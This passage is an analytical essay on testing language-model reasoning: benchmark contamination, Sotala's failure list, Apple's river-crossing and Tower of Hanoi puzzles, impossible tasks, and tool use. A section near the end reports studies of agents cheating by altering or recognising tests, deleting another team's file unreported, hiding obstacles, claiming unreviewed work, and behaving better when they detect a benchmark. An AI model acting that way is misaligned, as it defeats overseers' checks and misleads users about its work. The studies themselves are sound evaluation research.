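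Randomness can explain the overnight repairs if Smith mostly repeated questions that GPT-3 had answered badly. If GPT-3 answered such questions sensibly 80% of the time (again an invented figure), it would answer five of them sensibly on a second try about a third of the time. This explanation doesn't rule out an unannounced update between January and March, which could have made the model better at many questions at once.

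Companies do respond to embarrassing examples, as Anthropic's old prompt rule about counting letters shows. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* summarizes a 2024 talk in which François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued that companies routinely train their models to avoid a mistake once it becomes widely known. He said that a slightly different prompt can bring the mistake back. But companies evidently don't fix everything. In 2022, Marcus made the request for a picture of a horse riding an astronaut famous. He reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times he tried it in June 2025.

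### GPT-4 and the leaked questions

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it the fifteen prompts from Alexander's essay, and it answered all of them correctly. The reader did not try the rest of Marcus's examples. The reader had also first told GPT-4 to keep its answers short, but this probably made little difference.

Other readers objected that the prompts were almost certainly in the training data by then. One suspected that OpenAI had included them on purpose, and suggested rewording them. Another had already reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third pointed out that an accidental leak would not obviously help, since the web pages that quote Marcus's prompts also quote the wrong answers, and a model trained on those pages might learn to repeat the mistakes.

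That is a good argument against assuming that every leaked question has been solved, but it is weaker for these fifteen. Alexander had printed GPT-3's new answers in his essay, with a tick beside each correct one, so a model trained on that page would have seen right answers to most of the prompts. Marcus had complained in 2022 that outsiders couldn't rule out such additions to the training data, because the companies kept it secret.

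So the dispute over the leak could not be settled. The two reworded prompts were weak evidence, but each was stronger than any of the original fifteen.

### What each right answer is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a new model has either improved generally or received a patch for the published questions, and that its results on different questions are independent. It passes a published question with probability 0.90 if it has improved and 0.95 if it has a patch. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far a pass should shift one's opinion towards improvement, is

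$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{improvement})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{patch})} = \frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.95.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way, so a single pass provides almost no evidence. Even five passes out of five favour the patch by only about 1.3 to 1.

Now suppose that the tester writes new questions of the same kind, which the model passes with probability 0.85 if it has improved and 0.30 if it only has a patch. Five passes in five now give

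$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.30}\right)^5 \approx 183,$$

or about 180 to 1 in favour of general improvement. Someone who had thought a patch nine times as likely as improvement should now think improvement about twenty times as likely as a patch. Other results are less decisive:

| New questions passed, out of five | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 5 | Improvement, by about 180 to 1 |
| 4 | Improvement, by about 14 to 1 |
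| 3 | Neither |
| 2 | Patch, by about 13 to 1 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the five new questions are rewordings of one another, the model will tend to pass or fail them together, and in the worst case they count as a single question, which favours improvement by only 2.8 to 1. If the patch was broad, such as training on thousands of similar questions, it might raise the chance of passing a new question to 0.80, and five passes would then favour improvement by only 1.4 to 1.

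A pass on a published question is evidence that something has changed. If an improved model would pass 90% of the time and an unchanged one only 10%, a pass favours improvement over no change by 9 to 1. Alexander's retest was therefore reasonable evidence that newer models differed from older ones, though it couldn't show how.

### Sotala's refusal to be impressed

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) lists tasks that leading models failed and states that later success on them will be "zero evidence" that such models can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

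One task was a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with six named pieces and three empty squares. The models had to find the fewest moves needed to get from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 lost track of the pieces, one of which vanished and later reappeared. GPT-4.5 moved the pieces into place and stated, without argument, that 30 moves was the minimum. The right answer is 15. Each move shifts one piece by one square, and the distances the pieces have to travel add up to 15, so no solution can be shorter.

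The models had the knowledge needed to solve such puzzles. Sotala first asked Claude how to approach this kind of problem in general, and it named a suitable search algorithm. Sotala then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude had not tried writing a program when it was given the puzzle without the general question first.

He argues that these failures were surprising because models that can do so much else should have been able to do these tasks too, many of which a schoolchild could do. The failures suggest that the models' training doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks. A company could easily train a model on sliding puzzles, but that would show only that models learn what companies teach them. It wouldn't show whether the next model can handle the next unfamiliar task, as general intelligence requires.

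Sotala can legitimately count a failure as strong evidence and a later success as none, because a question stops being a fair sample once it becomes public. Dismissing a solved puzzle would have been an evasion if he had claimed that language models can't solve sliding puzzles, but he explicitly rejects that claim in the discussion below the post. He expects companies to be able to train models on all his tasks, and predicts that the models will still show puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks that nobody has trained them for. New questions can test that prediction and could prove him wrong.

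He also said he would change his mind if generalisation improved with model size at the rate it used to. On a related point, he had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change his conclusion. After some discussion, he realised that they could learn general habits, such as checking their own work for contradictions, and lowered the figure to at most 30%.

"Zero" is too strong because it assumes that every later success came from training on his list, and some came too soon for that. One reader gave the sliding puzzle to o1, a model older than the post, and it wrote a search program and got the right answer. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini within days of the post, too soon for training on it, and both gave the correct answer of 15 moves. The o3 model wrote the search program unprompted, something Sotala had found missing in other models. The puzzle was new to all three models,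 so his argument gives no reason to ignore these results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right algorithm but did not run it, and answered 23.

Another of his examples shows how a tester can get around this problem. The post describes o1 repeatedly losing at tic-tac-toe to a fork (two threats at once). In August 2025 a commenter found that GPT-5 still lost this way, but that its reasoning version blocked the fork and won. The failure had been public for months by then, but the commenter also tried a game on a four-by-four-by-four grid, and the reasoning version won that too. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weak, because the reasoning version moved first and the commenter admitted to playing imperfectly.

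The remaining weakness in Sotala's position is that he sets no pass mark. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so somebody will always find a puzzling deficiency. Sotala soon found one himself when Claude Opus 4 kept reporting that a coach's messages broke a ten-sentence limit because they had fewer than ten sentences. Outsiders also can't tell which tasks a company has trained on, so a sceptic can attribute any success to undisclosed training. Sotala is right that models should be tested on fresh items, but a fair test would also have to set the number of items and the expected score in advance.

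### How the forecasts have fared

Alexander's most specific forecast was a $100 bet, made in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor, that an image model would master five complicated prompts by June 2025. One prompt asked for a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. To win, Alexander needed at least one fully correct picture in ten for three of the five prompts. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that the best models managed 0 prompts in June 2022, 1 that September, 2 in January 2024 and, by Alexander's own grading, 3 in late 2024. GPT-4o got all five on June 1, 2025.

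He was right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about its speed. He had expected such flaws to disappear within months and declared victory in September 2022, but professional evaluators later disagreed. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They put the chance of success that year at 90%, but it didn't happen.

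The slow rise also suggests that nobody patched these prompts. They had been public since 2022, and a company that wanted to train on five sentences probably would not have needed three years. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports a similar improvement on requests that few people would bother to patch, such as a violin with no bridge. Davis repeated 17 old experiments, including earlier successes. ChatGPT had failed 11 of them in November 2024 after three attempts each, and by July 2025 it failed only four. It also failed one new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, but Davis had added that request after seeing ChatGPT struggle with pedals.

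Marcus has a good record of predicting that new failures would remain. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of them within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same. After Alexander won the image bet, Marcus accepted the result in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that it showed general mastery of composing scenes from parts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had found much the same with a new prompt about a fox, a raven and a newspaper. Keleher reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that in 2026 a newer OpenAI image model still could not draw a spider without its left front leg, though it removed a different one.

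His explanation for the failures has held up less well. In 2022 Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and doubted that more data would ever give such systems a model of the world. By September 2026, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he was calling a language model impressive for building symbolic models of new environments, though he took this as support for his case for symbols and left open how robust the ability was. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he still complains that the systems are unreliable, which is a much weaker charge than saying they lack an ability. He also allows that their reliability may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the money invested.

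Sotala expected models to keep raising their scores in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not to produce much that was new. The second prediction proved wrong for mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) responded that this could be a step towards AGI or a success confined to checkable problems, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. Sotala may therefore still be right to doubt that models will generalise beyond such problems.

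Two of the forecasts are not yet due. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old at such questions. Marcus predicted that clear failures in composing pictures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In 2025 he found half a dozen in less than an hour. That gives a rough baseline, but he did not record how many prompts he tried.

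## Tasks that are impossible or ill-posed

A failure counts against a model only if a better model could have succeeded. Sotala's sliding puzzle meets that condition because it can be solved in 15 moves. Some other well-known failures don't meet it, and arguments about them get confused because people use "impossible" for three different situations.

Some tasks have an answer that the model can't produce unaided. The model may have to count letters that it receives only inside larger tokens, or write an answer longer than its output limit for a single reply. An unsolvable task is well defined but provably has no solution, such as finding two even numbers that add up to seven. An ill-posed task has a missing, false or contradictory premise, so no single answer is correct. An example is asking how long a train takes to travel 300 kilometres without giving its speed.

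| Kind of task | Competent response |
|---|---|
| Beyond the model unaided | Use a tool, give a shorter equivalent such as a program, or say where the answer stops |
| Unsolvable | State that no solution exists and show why |
| Ill-posed | Point out the gap, then ask about it or answer on a stated assumption |

Each response acknowledges that the task can't be done as set, but they aren't interchangeable. It is a mistake for a model to conclude that no solution exists just because it failed to find one. A grading program that accepts only finished answers makes a different mistake, because it penalizes the best possible response to an unsolvable task. Both mistakes turned up in a dispute over a 2025 Apple paper.

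### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to know how well reasoning models reason. These are models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, while human contestants did better. So they chose four puzzles that can be made larger without any change to the rules:

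- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty square or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
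- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be in the company of another agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

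On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for all the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, made the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly but began to fail at around eight disks. It also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves, and usually broke a rule after about four.

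Shojaee and colleagues were also surprised to find that a model wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left. To their surprise, the models also failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They concluded that reasoning models still lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

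### Six pairs and three seats

In River Crossing, the boat had two seats when there were up to three pairs and three seats when there were more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) states that a three-seat boat works for at most five pairs, while a four-seat boat works for any number. The original experiments included crossings with six or more pairs, which were therefore unsolvable, and the simulator scored every attempt at them zero.

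A short program can prove that six pairs can't cross. Each of the twelve people is on one bank or the other, and so is the boat, which gives at most

$$2^{13} = 8{,}192$$

arrangements. The program starts with everyone on the near bank and lists every arrangement that one legal crossing can produce. It does the same from each new arrangement, and stops when it finds no more. If the list does not include the arrangement with everyone on the far bank, then no sequence of legal crossings leads there, however long it is.

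For six pairs, the search finishes almost immediately. Only 380 of the 8,192 arrangements obey the rule about agents, and the search reaches 188 of them. None of those 188 has more than six people on the far bank.

It can be checked by hand that the puzzle has no solution with six pairs. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with the right agent, so the boat can carry either one complete pair or all the agents from its bank. The best reachable position has three pairs across, and someone has to bring the boat back. If a pair returns, there are four agents on the near bank, and the boat holds only three people. If the three agents return, they undo the previous crossing. With five pairs, sending a pair back leaves only three agents on the near bank, who fit in the boat, and everyone can get across in 11 moves.

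This error damages Apple's conclusion less than some critics suggested. Shojaee and colleagues point out in a revised version of the paper that the unsolvable items can't explain why models failed with three pairs. The revised version covers only crossings with fewer than six pairs. They say this is because the "puzzle dynamics" shift at six pairs, where the optimal boat has four seats. That is an odd description, since six pairs can't cross at all in a boat with three seats.

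Lawsen (2025) overstates the opposite case in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, writing that models received zeros "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" but quoting no model that recognised one. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have discarded any reply that simply said "impossible".

Even that reply would have been weak evidence of understanding. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini without tools on several solvable crossings, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. It failed on all but the trivial ones, and in some cases confidently concluded that the puzzle was "logically impossible". If a model gives that answer for five pairs, it is correct only by accident when it gives the same answer for six. A fair test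 would therefore mix solvable and unsolvable crossings of similar size, and give full credit for "impossible" only with a valid reason.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and ten attempts at each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. Four seats make the puzzle easy, so this success doesn't refute Apple's result. Two complete pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their agent, so the rule is never broken. The plan takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings.

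The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, even though five pairs need only 11 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as Lawsen also argued. The rerun does not show that Apple was wrong about the models it tested, because the rerun used a different model.

### A list too long to write

The Tower of Hanoi raised the other problem, an answer that may be too long for the model to write. To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. So each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, and 15 disks take 32,767 moves.

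Lawsen's comment became the best-known version of this objection, although it began as a joke. Shin (2025), in a journal-club post also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, first presented it as research from Anthropic and later added a correction calling it satire. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. An early version assumed that a model had to write out its complete list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, models would run out of space at about seven disks, close to where they actually failed. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about 10 tokens per move and a limit of 64,000 tokens, the largest possible puzzle has

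$$n \approx \log_2\left(\frac{64{,}000}{10}\right) \approx 12.6$$

disks. Beyond 12 disks, then, a model would fail however well it reasoned, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from their results. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The output limit can't explain a collapse there.

A better explanation for some of the failures is that the models stopped working through the solution. Lawsen cites a reply in which a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". From about nine disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would often write that the full list was too long to work out by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then print a wrong list without reasoning through it. This would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. The model deserves only some credit for this, because a competent response would have ended with the algorithm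 or with a partial list marked as partial. It was a mistake to use the format reserved for the solution for a list the model had not worked out.

Small errors might explain the rest, since they add up over a long list of moves as they do in a long letter count. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But the same model would succeed 97% of the time with eight disks, so its error rate would have to be much higher to cause a collapse there.

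Apple's data suggest that they were, but also that the rate was not constant. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40. If a model makes one error in every 40 moves, it should complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{40}\right)^{31} \approx 0.46.$$

Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles. It failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. One would expect this if the model worked carefully through puzzles it rated as manageable and carelessly through the others. The pattern would also fit Apple's view that the models don't apply one general method at every size.

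Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the cause but not slips, since the most probable token can be wrong.

In the most useful rerun, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzle's current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this until it finished or failed. Because each reply was short, neither the output limit nor a tendency to avoid long lists should have mattered much. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns began to struggle at four disks, usually because they made legal moves that only shifted disks back and forth.

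This is good evidence that length was not the whole problem. Slips could still have accumulated, because the run needed 255 correct moves. But slips don't easily explain why the pairs of models looped, since their moves were legal but made no progress.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen also changed the question, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and admits there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

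The program is the better answer for anyone who wants the moves, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and many programs that solve it are online. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus called it embarrassing that models can't reliably solve the puzzle even though so much source code is available and a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn to do it. Mirzadeh, one of Apple's lead researchers, told him that solving the puzzle was not the only issue, and pointed to the experiment in which models received the algorithm and still failed.

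That experiment is the strongest part of Apple's case. A model given the right procedure doesn't need to discover it, so it must be failing to carry it out. When critics suggested that the models had memorised the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and got much the same result. Xu and Ma had found a similar split in letter counting, where programming models wrote correct counting programs but miscounted when asked directly.

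This result falls well short of showing that the models' reasoning is an illusion. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and a sensible programmer wouldn't try, but nobody concludes that programmers can't reason. People also rely heavily on rules of thumb that work on most problems and fail on some, so a reasoner can be fairly general without executing every algorithm perfectly. The defensible conclusion is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not be trusted to carry out long, exact procedures without running code. Anyone claiming a deeper limit would have to explain why it didn't stop the same models from writing working software.

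### The crossing with a Python interpreter

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer then gave models a Python interpreter, which Apple had withheld. Both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved the crossings with two to five pairs, usually by writing the kind of search described above. Without tools, o4-mini had been unable to solve the five-pair crossing.

With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o and o4-mini both started from a flawed plan. GPT-4o used Python to carry out its plan and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini used Python to simulate its plan and, when the plan failed in simulation, switched to moving the actors and agents in pairs, which works. Khan and colleagues interpret this as a difference between acting on a strategy and being able to revise it. The example is instructive, but it is a single case, and they report no success rates.

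GPT-4o had ruled out an exhaustive search for 20 pairs as too large. That is true for a program that tracks all 40 people individually, since they and the boat have about 2.2 trillion possible arrangements. But the pairs are interchangeable, so a program needs to count only how many actors and agents are on each bank, which leaves 122 legal cases. Access to Python made no difference to this step, because the simplification had to come before the code.

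Apple's researchers had deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model with a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the student understands. That is a fair reason to test without tools, but the result applies only to what models can do without them, and most people now use these models with tools attached.

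### Why a solver does not rescue an ill-posed task

A model with a Python interpreter can write a search program for the crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat, run it, and report that no crossing exists. The interpreter doesn't help if the user forgot to say how many seats the boat has.

To write the program, the model has to choose a number for the boat's capacity. If it chooses three, the program proves that no crossing exists, and if it chooses four, the program finds one. Both programs are correct, but each solves a problem that the user didn't pose. Running either one can't show that the user never gave a capacity, because the model supplied it while writing the code. The model has to notice a missing premise while it is turning the user's words into a formal problem, before it routes anything to a tool.

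A model could also write a program that tries every capacity, and then report that the answer depends on the boat's capacity. This may be better than asking the user, since it covers every case. But a model would write that program only if it had already detected that the capacity was missing.

Contradictory premises are a harder case for this argument, because a solver can sometimes detect them. Suppose the user says that the boat holds three people and also that every trip must carry four. If the model enters both conditions, the solver will report that there is no solution. It would report the same for six pairs in a three-seat boat, where the premises are consistent but the crossing is impossible. The model still has to work out whether the user has made a mistake or has asked a sensible question with a negative answer. And if the model omits one of the conditions, perhaps because it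 looks like a typing error, the solver may return a plan without any warning.

False premises often go unnoticed in the same way. A user might ask which pair should cross last when six pairs use a three-seat boat. A model that answers as if the crossing were possible can name a pair without running the search that would show the question has no answer.

Apple's prompt asked "How should they cross the river?", which presupposes that they can, so the six-pair item could be called ill-posed. "Unsolvable" is the better label, because the rules are complete and "they can't" is the one correct answer. Whether a task is ill-posed or unsolvable, a model needs to check the question's assumptions before trying to answer it.

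### Whether models say that a task can't be done

Some benchmarks contain ill-posed tasks by accident, such as the SWE-bench Verified problems whose tests and descriptions didn't match. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such conflicts deliberately. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. A model can then pass only by departing from the description, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests or by altering them. A model's cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that it passes. Leading models of 2025 often cheated.

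The design is clever because the ideal cheating rate is known in advance to be zero. But a model can also score zero because it is too weak to work out how to trick the tests, or because it writes the right code and never mentions the conflict. The competent response is to follow the description, leave the test failing and tell the user why, and the cheating rate doesn't measure how often a model does this.

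AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, comes closer to measuring that. It collects questions that a model should decline to answer outright, including some with missing information or false premises. Many leading models answered them anyway, and extra training in reasoning tended to make this worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for cheating. All the frontier models tested exploited loopholes in their instructions, and reasoning training substantially raised the rate. A likely cause is that developers train reasoning on problems with checkable answers. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards a model for replying that there isn't one.

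By late 2026 the best models cheated much less on some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Of two models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

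These figures can't be compared with the cheating rates on impossible tasks, because an honest agent can usually complete the task in Gray Swan's scenarios. Rates also depend on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models chances to skip checks or tamper with the grading, and found that they did so at rates between 0% and 13.9%.

A model that doesn't cheat can still fail to say that something went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", which concerns obstacles that stop a model from doing its work. In its announcement of the new models, OpenAI reported that in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol failed to mention such obstacles, for example a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. So the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test had become worse at reporting obstacles. OpenAI greatly reduced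 the omissions in Codex, its programming agent, by adding instructions to the prompt, but this fix also works only where those instructions are present.

Agents are no more forthcoming when a task is possible but long. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 leading agents that were asked to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, included a warning that its Tower of Hanoi list was too long before it printed a wrong one.

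Cheating rates may also be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the LessWrong user peralice placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work in a single environment. If they hold more widely, models that recognise a test will appear more willing to admit that a task can't be done than they are in ordinary use.

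## Delegating work to tools and subprocesses

A Python interpreter does nothing until a model calls it, and then it works only on what the model has written. That is how two models with the same interpreter could end up with a valid plan and an invalid one for the same 20-pair river crossing. Handing work to a tool takes five steps:

1. Notice that the task needs a tool.
2. Choose the tool.
3. State the task in the tool's terms.
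4. Run the tool.
5. Check the result and report it.

Suppose three friends share a dinner bill of £86.40, including £18 for wine, and one of them doesn't drink. They ask a chatbot what each of them owes. The model has to turn that question into sums before a calculator can help. The food cost £68.40, so each person owes £22.80, and the two drinkers owe another £9 each. If the model enters 86.40 ÷ 3 instead, the calculator correctly returns 28.80, but none of the friends owes that amount. The model might still catch the mistake before answering if it checks whether the non-drinker is paying for wine.

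So a perfect calculator doesn't make a perfect system. Here is a calculation with invented numbers. There is only one tool, so the model has nothing to choose. It notices that it needs the calculator on 70% of problems. When it does, it states the sum correctly 95% of the time, the calculator never makes a mistake, and the model reports the result correctly 98% of the time. The share of problems that the system solves with the calculator is

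$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 1.00 \times 0.98 \approx 0.65.$$

Stating every sum perfectly would raise the 0.65 only to 0.69, but noticing the need for the tool 90% of the time would raise it to 0.84. The system's total score would be higher than 0.65, because the model answers the 30% of problems where it doesn't notice the need by itself. If it gets half of those right, the total is about 0.80.

### Whether models notice

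Small models do seem to be weak at noticing when they need a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, some easy and some very hard. They counted a problem as needing the calculator for a given model if that model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator for 1,623 problems but called it on only 419 of them. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B called it on 25% of the problems that needed it and 31% of those that didn't.

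Qwen3-8B looks much better, calling the calculator on 438 of its 578 hard problems. But it also called it on 45% of the problems it could reliably do alone, so its better result comes partly from calling the calculator often. Unnecessary calls do little harm with a calculator but can do more with other tools, since *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that tool calls can lower a model's performance on tasks it already does well without them.

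Cheng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem needed the calculator. It often did moderately well on arithmetic. Most mismatches between needing the calculator and using it arose when the internal signal was right but the model didn't act on it, which they call a knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" may overstate it, because the classifier could be detecting something as simple as the length of the numbers in the problem. Still, Claude showed a similar gap on Sotala's sliding puzzle, where it knew the right algorithm but didn't run it unprompted.

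### Who chose the route

How much a tool call reveals about a model also depends on whether the model decided to make it. If a designer writes a rule into the harness that sends any message containing an equation to a calculator, for instance, the model has no part in the decision. Such a rule works on "3 − 1 = ?" but misses a question about a dinner bill that is written without an equation.

The company AI21 Labs used a trained router instead of such rules. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that sends each input to one of several modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a smaller language model. If no module fits, the input goes to a general language model. Developers can add a module by retraining only the router.

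The published experiments concern the third step, turning a question into a sum. Karpas and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to extract the numbers and the operation from questions such as "How much is 58 plus 12" and pass them to a calculator. Since the calculator did the arithmetic, every error came from passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. These are some of the results:

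| Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit additions | Nine-digit additions | 100% |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| Addition | Subtraction | 96% |
| Addition | Division | 47.7% |
| Questions with one operation | Two additions | 100% |
| Questions with one operation | An addition and a multiplication, in that order | 1% |

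The result for long numbers is impressive because the training set contained only 40 one-digit sums. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got every two-digit addition right but only 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions. With a calculator, the length of the numbers hardly matters, because copying nine digits is not much harder than copying one.

But the wording matters a lot. The 1% comes from questions like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?", which Karpas and colleagues suspect are hard because both operations come before their numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the system got 78% of questions about a sum and a ratio right, and those had much the same form. Someone who tested the system only on increasingly long numbers would have concluded that it had mastered arithmetic.

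These tests also did not measure whether the system could notice that a question needed a tool or choose the right one, because every question was arithmetic and went to the calculator. The paper left the problem of routing inputs among many modules to a separate discussion.

### A model that learns to call tools

In *Toolformer*, from Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) moved decisions about tool use into the language model itself. They wanted the model to learn when to call a tool, which one to call and what to send it, without people labelling thousands of examples. They gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a second language model that answers factual questions.

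The training data came from ordinary web text. The researchers wrote a few examples of how to use each tool and had the model insert possible calls into the text. For example, in a sentence that says that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it might insert a call for 400 ÷ 1,400 just before "29%". Software then ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following words easier to predict:

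$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \geq \tau$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the following words, and *τ* is a threshold the researchers chose. For the error "without", they used the lower of two values, the error with no call and the error with the call but not its result. They therefore kept a call only if the result itself helped. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

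The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters. On ASDiv, a set of mathematical word problems, the trained version scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% when the researchers blocked its tool calls. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Across three such benchmarks, the trained model called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems but solved only 29% to 44% of them. The difficulty can't have been recognizing when to use the calculator. The model must often have entered the wrong calculation, or met a problem that needed more than the single call it was allowed.

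Some of the gain remained even with the calls blocked. Ordinary GPT-J scored 7.5% on ASDiv, and a version trained on the same text without calls scored 9.6%, so seeing worked calculations had apparently taught the model some arithmetic, as Schick and colleagues also guess. On another benchmark, though, the difference was barely a point.

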